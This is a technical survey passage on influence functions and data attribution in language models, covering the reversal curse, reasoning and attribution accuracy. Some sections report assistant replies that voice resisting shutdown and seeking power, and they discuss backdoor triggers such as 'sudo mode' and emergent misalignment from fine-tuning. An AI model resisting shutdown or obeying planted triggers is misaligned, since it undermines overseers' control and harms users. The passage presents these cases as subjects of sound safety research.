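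Low influence scores do not rule out copying. Grosse and colleagues tested whether their method could detect copying by running six queries that contained famous passages. The most influential sequences always included the exact passage. The top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top sequence for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, probably because one more copy of a very common sentence barely changes the model. The content of the influential sequences is therefore better evidence of copying than their scores.

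Apart from such quotations, they found no reply from the assistant that copied a whole sentence or followed the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph. They used keyword-filtered searches because a bias towards shared words helps when looking for copies. They acknowledge that the model may have memorized text in subtler ways. The famous passages were also an easy test because they appear many times in the training text. A passage that appears once or twice would be much harder to find in a sample of about 1% of the corpus.

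### From shared words to shared themes

Influential sequences mostly shared words with the query in the smallest model, but shared its subject or style in the largest. The table describes sequences that Grosse and colleagues printed for seven queries, with their scores in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Should an assistant trade harmlessness for helpfulness? | A comment containing "a race to the bottom", a phrase from the reply (0.681) | Advice on designing a cleaning robot's objectives (0.126) |
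| A joke about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | News about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit on Scottish islands (0.096) |
| A word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit about clips on an elevator (0.411) | A worked explanation of averages (0.081) |
| Code for binary search, with uninformative variable names | The letters A, B and C, repeated (0.149) | Binary search written in another programming language (0.015) |
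| A plan for making many paperclips | The word "paper", repeated (0.910) | An article on machines that might hide their abilities (0.075) |
| An assistant's wish to become superintelligent | Instructions for a Minecraft server (0.229) | An essay on machines that resist being switched off (0.088) |
| How economists measure inflation | An economics text naming the Consumer Price Index (0.122) | An exam question naming the same index (0.055) |

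Some of these examples are hand-picked, since the sequences shown for the largest model on the word problem, the code and the paperclip plan ranked second, third and fourth. The longer lists of top-ranked sequences are more convincing. For the Bieber joke, all of the smallest model's top 50 sequences contained keywords from the query, while the largest model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. Grosse and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to read the top few sequences for seven queries without telling them where the text came from, and the workers found most of the sequences relevant.

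Part of the contrast may come from the choice of queries, many of which were replies from an assistant larger than any of the four models. A model with 810 million parameters would be unlikely to write the Bieber joke, so much of the query gradient may come from individual words to which it assigns low probability, such as "Nickelback". Any sequence containing those words would then score highly. The inflation query, a simple fact, is consistent with this explanation, because the smallest model's top sequences for such facts often contained the information needed to complete them.

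Shared words cannot easily explain influence between languages. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query and a query about the composition of water into Korean and Turkish. For each model, they measured how much the ten most influential English sequences affected the translated versions. The effect was close to zero in the smallest model and grew gradually with model size, which suggests that larger models store more of what they learn in a form shared across languages. The test covered only two queries, but it is probably the clearest evidence in the study that generalization becomes more abstract with scale.

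### Where in the network the influence lies

The lower, middle and upper layers of the largest model contributed about equally to influence when averaged over 50 queries, with 500 sequences for each, but the distribution varied between queries. Most of the influence was in the upper layers for simple facts and memorized quotations, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, code and translation. For role-playing queries, it was also mainly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers.

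Grosse and colleagues ranked training sequences by influence using only a third of the layers at a time. In one query, the assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent, gather resources and "survive and thrive". With the upper layers, the top sequence was a management text about organizations that "survive and thrive" in a changing environment. With the lower layers, it was speculation about fake "superintelligent video". With the middle layers, it was an essay on why a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch.

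Many earlier studies saved time by computing influence through only the final layer. For a language model, that shortcut would probably favour sequences that share the query's wording and miss some that share its ideas.

### Facts that work in only one direction

One of the simplest queries used the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". The most influential training sequences all contained the name and a phrase close to the one in the prompt. Surprisingly, the phrase consistently came before the name.

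Grosse and colleagues tested this with invented facts, so that the model could not already know them. They used the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff", wrote many possible training sentences and measured the influence of each. The sentences did not have to be in the corpus, because an influence estimate needs only a sequence's gradient, which one can compute for any text.

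| Training sentence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Same fact in the same order, reworded | Consistently high |
| Name removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Reduced |
| Unrelated sentence | Near zero |
| Name first, then the office | Much lower, but not zero |
| Name first, office removed | The same as with the office |

The last row shows that the remaining influence of a reversed sentence comes from the name alone. Training on the reversed sentence makes "Zorald Pfaff" a little more likely in general, but not as an answer to this particular question. A second invented fact, about a substance called gleem, showed the same pattern.

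The order of the languages also mattered in translation. For a query with an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, the top 100 sequences mostly had English before Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order within these sequences reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. The example they print shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030, a factor of about four. However, a sequence containing only Mandarin scored 0.020. Subtracting this from both figures leaves 0.096 and 0.010, so the influence that depends on having both languages falls by a factor of nearly ten.

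Their explanation is that a transformer's lower layers build a representation of the words already read, and its upper layers turn that representation into a prediction. To answer the query, the model must recognize "first President" in its lower layers and produce "George Washington" in its upper ones. Training on the reversed sentence teaches it to recognize Washington and produce the office, which changes different weights.

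The K-FAC formulas lead to the same expectation. Ignoring damping, one token of a training sequence $z$ and one token of a query $q$ contribute

$$\big(a_q^\top A^{-1} a_z\big)\big(g_q^\top B^{-1} g_z\big)$$

to the influence through one layer, where $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ its output gradient. The first factor compares what the layer receives in the two texts, and the second compares how its output should change. If either is close to zero, so is the product. A reversed sentence can match the query's target when it introduces the name, but at that point the model has not yet read anything about the office.

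This result applies to small changes around the finished model. Grosse and colleagues point out that full training might still teach a model to reverse facts through processes that influence functions cannot represent, so testing this required training a model.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues ran such a test in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They invented facts about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always put the name first, 30 always put the description first, and 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that facts can be reversed. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order it appeared in, then asked questions in both directions. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave the exact answer.

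| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Given a description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Berglund and colleagues found the same failure in smaller versions of GPT-3 and in Llama-7B, and a much larger dataset did not help. However, models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the failure concerns what training stores in the weights.

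They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. The second test also used only parents GPT-4 had already named correctly.

The two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Berglund and colleagues measured actual behaviour, but in models fine-tuned on artificial sentences. Grosse and colleagues examined pretrained models, but they relied on a series of approximations, and outsiders could not inspect the models. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on artificial facts and found the same complete failure. Together, these results confirm the influence analysis's main prediction for facts that a model sees in one order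 only.

Later work shows that the failure depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen strings such as names intact, and found large improvements. They argue that ordinary training will not solve the problem even with trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare.

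A model can also learn to answer in both directions without storing a single, reversible fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that hide words and ask the model to restore them. The model could answer reversed questions only when training had made it predict the entity those questions ask for. Measurements of its internal representations suggested that it stored the two directions as separate entries. This supports the central idea in the 2023 explanation, that learning one direction does not update the other.

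The limitation may not be permanent even for models that read from left to right. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to overcome it by adding a form of regularization to the training data. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that a test must use a reversal that follows logically from the original statement. For instance, "Paris is beautiful" does not imply that anything beautiful is Paris, so a model would be correct not to swap the two.

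### Imitation or planning

The reply about shutdown was one of three in which the assistant talked like a machine with dangerous goals. In another, the user asked for a plan to produce paperclips and told the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. It proposed defending the factory against shutdown and continuing production until resources ran out. In the third, it described its own goals as gaining power and ensuring its survival.

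For the largest model, the sequence with the most influence on the shutdown reply came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave. The second most influential sequence described a man dying of thirst in a desert and didn't involve a machine. For the other two replies, almost all the top sequences were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at humanity's expense.

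Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating, at a fairly abstract level, what it had read about how such characters and machines behave. They found no near-identical sentences, so the model was not simply copying. Imitation is also a simpler explanation than planning, and they saw no influential sequences about complex plans, which they would have expected if the replies had come from planning.

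They call this only weak evidence against planning. It has an important gap, because a model might learn to plan from a vast number of examples that each have a tiny influence, and none of these would appear near the top of the list. The articles about AI risk also do little to separate the two explanations, because they share a subject with the replies and would probably rank highly even if the model had done some planning.

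The distinction itself is also not entirely clear. The coffee-robot essay, among the top sequences for the reply about goals, explains that a machine might resist shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. A model that learned from this passage could have picked up the reasoning along with the behaviour. The influence score would be the same whether the model had learned the argument or only the kind of thing such machines say.

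Grosse and colleagues were also unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model behind the assistant, because influence patterns changed so much with model size. Their analysis left out fine-tuning. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of three replies from 2023, but it is not a finding about later systems.

### Procedures behind simple reasoning

Arithmetic makes it easier to tell recalling an answer from working it out, because one can check whether the answer appears in the influential text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. For each model, they used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step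 arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations.

For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. The table shows the share of questions for which they found it.

| Type of question | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's figure is probably lower because its factual questions were more obscure. The data contained at least parts of the answers to some reasoning questions. In a random part of the sample, Ruis and colleagues found documents with solution steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and none of these documents had ranked in the top 500. But they found a complete answer for only one of the 20.

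Text that showed how to solve such problems did rank highly. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the top documents for reasoning as in the training data overall.

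The scores also depended more on the procedure a question required than on its particular numbers. If a document helped with one slope question, it tended to help with the others, whereas the scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, the correlation mostly disappeared. However, some of the correlation between reasoning questions seemed to come from how the models formatted their steps.

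The models may instead have retrieved their answers from rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the documents they found were so relevant. Contrary to their expectations, the top documents in the larger model had a greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, although one might expect a general procedure to draw on a wider range of sources. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, but say the result could also be noise.

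The study shows that solving simple problems can depend on learned procedures. It did not retrain either model without the influential pretraining documents, so it does not show how many of those documents the models needed.

### Changing the data and training again

Three studies from 2026 went further, using influence scores to change the training data and then retraining. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* looked for the origins of induction heads, the attention circuits that copy patterns. Its query was a score for how well a particular head copied patterns, and it calculated influence over only that head's weights.

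The experiments used four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, during the part of training in which these heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had no such effect. Many of the influential samples looked like poor training text, including repetitive LaTeX and XML code and one string that repeated the same four letters. Such repetition could plausibly help form a circuit that copies patterns.

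The models reached similar final scores whichever samples were removed or repeated. The heads still developed noticeably even when 95% of the samples contributed nothing to the training updates. The influential samples therefore changed the speed of learning more than its outcome. Influence functions cannot represent how these heads form, but the experiments suggest that the method can identify data that speeds up their formation, at least when applied to the period when they form.

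Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, asked how models learn rules of grammar from sentences that do not contain the construction in question. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested 15 grammatical phenomena. Each test compared a correct sentence $x^+$ with an incorrect one $x^-$, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The query measured the model's preference between them:

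$$-\log \sigma\big(\log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that directly contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and retrained the model from the same starting point. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

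Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on others by 0.3. The influential sentences tended to share parts of the relevant grammatical structure, at a median of 4.7 times the rate in the random group. Shared vocabulary did not explain the drop, since removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar words lowered accuracy less.

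These models were less than a tenth of the size of the smallest one in the 2023 study, whose influential sequences mostly matched the query's words. The form of the query may explain much of the difference. Dai and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical sentences, so much of the effect of the shared words cancels out, and they averaged over hundreds of pairs for each phenomenon. A query based on one long reply has neither advantage, which may have produced some of the word matching in 2023.

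Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, make a similar criticism of single-reply queries and propose a different solution. They replace the reply with a concept, which they represent as a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer. The query becomes

$$f_v(x) = v^\top a_\ell(x),$$

where $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ on a test input $x$. For example, $v$ might be a direction that researchers have already linked to "evil" replies. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, with EK-FAC for the curvature.

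They applied this to fine-tuning, which Anthropic had called the most exciting next use of influence functions in 2023. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again.

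Filtering substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting. For "evil" replies from Qwen, ranking by concept worked best on all four datasets, and the results for Llama and for sycophancy were broadly similar. But much simpler methods often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Time (seconds) |
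|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The vector filter takes the inner product of $v$ with the model's activation on each training example. Projection difference first subtracts the activation for the reply the model would have given on its own. Neither method uses gradients or curvature. If developers have a direction that represents the trait they want to remove, they may not need an influence function to find the harmful examples. They would still need another method when they do not know what the relevant examples have in common, as with the sentences that taught the grammar models.

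## How accurate the estimates are

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF to see how well it carries out the calculation. Readers will also want to know whether the passages it lists as influential are the right ones, and whether the model would have behaved differently without them. Each question needs its own test, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four kinds of test

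- Agreement with the PBRF tests the curvature approximation and the solver. It doesn't show what retraining would do.
- The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions about retraining. Researchers train the model many times, each time on a random subset $S_k$ of the data, and record an output $f$, such as the loss on a test example. They predict the same output by adding up the influence scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two.
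- Recovery tests look at the top of the ranking. Researchers plant examples in the training data, or identify the sentences that contain a certain fact, and count how many of them rank highly.
- Intervention tests change the data. Researchers remove, repeat or rewrite the top-ranked examples, train again, and compare the result with the same change to random examples.

In symbols, the LDS is

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta_{S_k})\big\}_k,\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_k}\tau_i\Big\}_k\Big),$$

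where $\theta_{S_k}$ are the parameters after training on subset $S_k$ and $\rho$ is the rank correlation.

A made-up case shows how far these tests can disagree. Suppose 1,000 documents affect the log-probability of a reply and their effects simply add up. Ten documents state the fact in the reply, and each raises the log-probability by 0.1. Of the other 990, half raise it by 0.05 and half lower it by 0.05. If each random subset includes every document with probability one half, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual outputs is

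$$\frac{\sum_i t_i\,\tau_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^2}},$$

where $t_i$ is the true effect of document $i$. (The rank correlation is close to this.) Method A gives the ten documents a score of 1 and everything else 0. Method B is exactly right about the 990 and gives the ten documents 0.

| | Of the ten documents, found in the top ten | Correlation over random subsets | Fall in log-probability after removing the top ten |
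|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |

Like the 2023 comparison with the PBRF, the LDS mostly reflects ordinary documents rather than the few ranked highest. Recovery tests avoid this problem, but they work only if researchers already know which examples should rank highly.

### A negative result

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran recovery tests on Llama 2 and Mistral, two chat models with 7 billion parameters each, and concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged.

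They compared LiSSA with DataInf, a faster approximation for models tuned in this way, and with the plain product of the two gradients, which ignores curvature. They also tried RepSim, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and uses no gradients. In the first task, 20 examples of a model complying with harmful requests were hidden among harmless ones, and the query was a harmful reply from the fine-tuned model. In the second, the right answer was any training example from the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or the same type of arithmetic problem. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind for Llama 2. The chance figures assume classes of equal size.

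| Task | Chance | No curvature | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 25% | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 20% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar exercises, 10 classes | 10% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
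| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 10% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

A third task used trigger phrases, such as "sudo mode", that made the model comply with harmful requests. With one trigger in the data, the gradient methods found a matching example for Llama 2 about 72% of the time. With five triggers, their success rate fell to between 26% and 43%, while RepSim's stayed at 100%.

The harmful examples caused the harmful replies. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data alone left the success rate of harmful requests at 0.48%, and adding the harmful examples raised it to 90.48%. So the low scores in the third row are due to the methods failing, not to a flaw in the test.

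A score of 0.3% is also far worse than guessing, which suggests that a few harmless examples ranked first for almost every query. For instance, LiSSA's top example for a question about insider trading was an explanation of linear regression. Examples with very large gradients can cause this. Sindlinger and colleagues prevent it by scaling every gradient to length 1, but the formula in Li and colleagues' paper does not include this step. On Mistral, LiSSA scored 21.2% in the same test, which is poor but better than chance.

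RepSim also did less well further down its ranking. When 8% of the data was harmful, its top 20 included about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 but only 16% for Mistral.

### Do the causes apply to EK-FAC?

Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC or pretraining data, so it matters whether their three explanations extend to them.

They first blame the inverse Hessian. They argue that if a Hessian has few nonzero eigenvalues for its size, its inverse with damping $\lambda$ is close to $1/\lambda$ times the identity matrix, and the curvature drops out of the formula. This is true in most directions but not in the ones that affect the influence estimate, because the gradient of a training example has no component in any direction where the Gauss-Newton curvature of the training loss is zero. With damping of 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a flat direction but 0.16 in a direction with a curvature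 of 6.

LiSSA scored almost the same as the plain gradient product, so curvature evidently made little difference in these experiments, and the reason may have been that the damping was large compared with the curvature. Grosse and colleagues scaled their damping to each layer's curvature, which preserves the differences between steep directions, and their rankings changed greatly when they left the curvature out. So this first explanation does not seem to apply to EK-FAC on pretrained models.

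The second cause is uncertain convergence. Li and colleagues measured the methods' accuracy throughout fine-tuning and found that it was low and unstable for influence functions but steady for RepSim. This explanation does extend to pretrained models, which also stop short of a minimum. It weakens any claim that the estimates predict the effects of retraining, but it doesn't affect their agreement with the PBRF, which starts from wherever training stopped.

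Li and colleagues consider the third cause the most fundamental. Influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on harmful data moved the parameters just as far but raised compliance by 91 percentage points.

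The influence formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the query, so only movement that affects the query counts, and two changes of equal length can have very different influence. The choice of query is more open to objection, because the log-probability of one particular reply is not the same as a tendency to comply. This problem affects EK-FAC on a pretrained model as much as LiSSA on a fine-tuned one.

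### Whether better curvature helps

Influence functions rest on assumptions that networks violate, so a more accurate Hessian might not give more accurate scores. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks trained to classify 8-by-8 images of digits, which were small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They went from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in four steps, each adding one simplification. To compute the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each half, or about 5,000 networks for every setting.

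They measured the error of an approximate inverse $\hat H^{-1}$ by multiplying a training gradient $v$ by it and then by the exact Hessian, which should return $v$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v - v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

Across the settings, a lower error went with a higher LDS. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much each step of approximation contributes to the total gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, for a network with eight layers after 10 and 1,000 passes through the data.

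| Simplification | Share of curvature error, 10 passes | Share of LDS loss, 10 passes | Share of curvature error, 1,000 passes | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of Hessian | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| No links between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

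Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 3.5% of the curvature error but most of the drop in LDS. This fits the account by Bae and colleagues, in which the Gauss-Newton matrix is the right one for the PBRF before convergence but can be unsuitable for predicting the results of retraining.

According to the paper's abstract, K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the curvature error and most of the influence loss. They did cause most of the curvature error in most of the eight settings, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounted for more than 46% of the LDS loss. Correcting the eigenvalues is worthwhile, but these figures suggest that EK-FAC still loses accuracy by ignoring the links between layers, which grew stronger in deeper networks.

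It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Hong and colleagues tested no transformers. They also discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude instead of using damping. EK-FAC calculations normally include damping, which hides some of the differences between curvature matrices. The gaps between methods narrowed as training went on, so the shares for 1,000 passes are shares of a smaller total.

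### Compressed gradients

TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar take the opposite approach and accept a cruder calculation in return for speed. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix $P$ that shortens it to a few thousand numbers, and they estimate the curvature from the shortened gradients. In outline, the score is

$$\phi(q)^\top\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(z_i)\phi(z_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi(z), \qquad \phi(z)=P\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

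The three differ in how they build $P$ and the curvature estimate. One option is to shorten a layer's inputs and its output gradients separately. Shortening each to 64 numbers reduces the gradient of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs from a million numbers to 4,096, which is few enough to store.

*dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, compares compressed and full methods on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It measures accuracy by rank correlation with a form of leave-one-out score for one particular training run. Full EK-FAC reached a correlation of 0.40 and took 57 minutes to score 64 queries on one graphics processor. TrackStar reached 0.37 in six minutes, and EK-FAC with compressed gradients reached 0.30 in two. On another model in the same comparison, compression did not lower the correlation, which was 0.70 with compression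 and 0.66 for full EK-FAC.

A correlation of 0.40 is modest, but it is one of the few figures for EK-FAC at this size that come from leaving examples out of training rather than from comparing estimates with the PBRF.

### SOURCE and MAGIC

Differentiating through training gives more accurate predictions where it is feasible. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, and Ilyas and Engstrom also report values close to 1 in their other settings when they removed only about 1% of the data. The other methods often stayed below 0.4. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, not just the ranking. It needs a new pass for each query, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that this one pass predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data.

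Outsiders could not easily check such results at first. *Bergson* (2026) describes an attribution library with what it calls the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. In the comparison on OLMo-3-7B, neither MAGIC nor SOURCE could run, because their code has to control training and the model came with its own training software. Most groups that want to explain an existing model will have the same problem.

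### Influence without an inverse

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse Hessian by looking at many slightly different versions of the model. Imagine drawing parameters at random near the trained ones, favouring those with a low training loss:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^N\beta_i L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\Big).$$

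All the weights $\beta_i$ are 1 to begin with. Differentiating the average of $f$ with respect to one of them gives a covariance:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\theta),\,L(z_i,\theta)\big).$$

A training passage has a positive influence on the query's completion if the versions of the model that predict the passage well also assign a high probability to the completion. Estimating this influence requires only running the sampled models on both texts.

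The usual formula is a special case. If the training loss is quadratic and $f$ and $L(z_i,\theta)$ are close to linear over the range of the samples, the parameters have covariance $\frac1N(H+\frac{\gamma}{N}I)^{-1}$. The influence is then

$$-\frac1N\,\nabla f^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{N}I\Big)^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^s),$$

which is the damped formula with $\lambda=\gamma/N$. When the loss is not quadratic, the covariance still has a meaning, even if the Hessian has no inverse.

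The paper claims that the method matches the accuracy of the best classical influence functions and scales better with model size, to billions of parameters. The method is most useful for examining a small number of texts in detail, because it doesn't require fitting a curvature matrix first. It is much less suited to searching 10 million sequences, because each sampled model has to be run on every training example under study.

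### Known examples in pretraining data

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most careful recovery test so far on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test items that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, so the removed sentences plausibly made the difference.

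Each item paired a correct sentence $s^+$ with an incorrect one $s^-$, and they ranked 5 million training sentences by the difference in influence between the two:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-).$$

They then measured what share of the top ten sentences contained the target. K-FAC scored highest on all four constructions, reaching 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". It reached at most 51% on the other two. TrackStar scored highest on facts, with at most 35%. The version without curvature scored lowest throughout.

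BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, found reflexives perfectly because they always contain one of a few words. It matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on everything else.

However, a sentence without the target can still be relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but a model could learn from it that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences without the target were linguistically relevant in some similar way, so the share of sentences with the target probably understates how many are relevant.

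The results for facts are harder to defend. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% named just one. Some of the sentences naming one part could be real influences, because a model can often guess a capital from how often a city appears. But 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to length 1, which was meant to correct a different error but seems to give very short sentences too much weight.

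The models were small, and each came from a single training run. Outside a test like this, an analyst also has no matching incorrect sentence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for two of the constructions and for facts, but was not enough for reflexives or words such as "anymore" that need a negation.

### Why gradient methods miss the source of a fact

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), used invented facts to find out what makes attribution fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. The query then asked for a function's value in a format that none of these documents used. For a function described in $N$ documents, a method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in its top $N$.

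With one document per function, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC scored 0.70. With 50, TRAK fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC fell to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's score to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. The other gradient methods, including SOURCE, always scored below 0.35. SOURCE had usually predicted the results of retraining better than EK-FAC had, so this is a real example of the hypothetical case at the start of the section.

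RepSim was nearly perfect in Li and colleagues' tests but weak in all of these. This is probably because harmful requests differ in kind from harmless ones, and activations capture that difference well, whereas fifty made-up functions differ only in which name goes with which value. BM25 did well because every function had a unique name.

When Yu and colleagues looked at scores for individual tokens, they found that the evidence for a fact sat in a few tokens and that averaging over the document drowned it out. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, then

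$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.5 for a token to which the model assigns a probability of 50%, and 0.01 for one to which it assigns 99%. Once a model has learned a fact well, the token that expresses it therefore produces almost no gradient.

The influence formula is strictly correct in giving such a token little influence, because weighting it slightly more would change almost nothing. But someone looking for the source of a fact wants to know where the model learned it.

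Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual loss with the log-odds loss on the right-hand side and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In the hardest version of the function test, the plain gradient product's score rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the new loss alone and to 1.00 with both changes.

They also ran an intervention test on an existing benchmark of facts, removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. At the largest number of removals, factual accuracy fell by 30% with the standard EK-FAC ranking, compared with 8% for TRAK and 7% for the plain gradient product. The drop grew to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes and to 40% for TRAK with the new loss. Giving up the exact derivative improved the predictions about retraining, which suggests that the standard formula misses part of what people want from attribution.

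### Removing, repeating and rewriting

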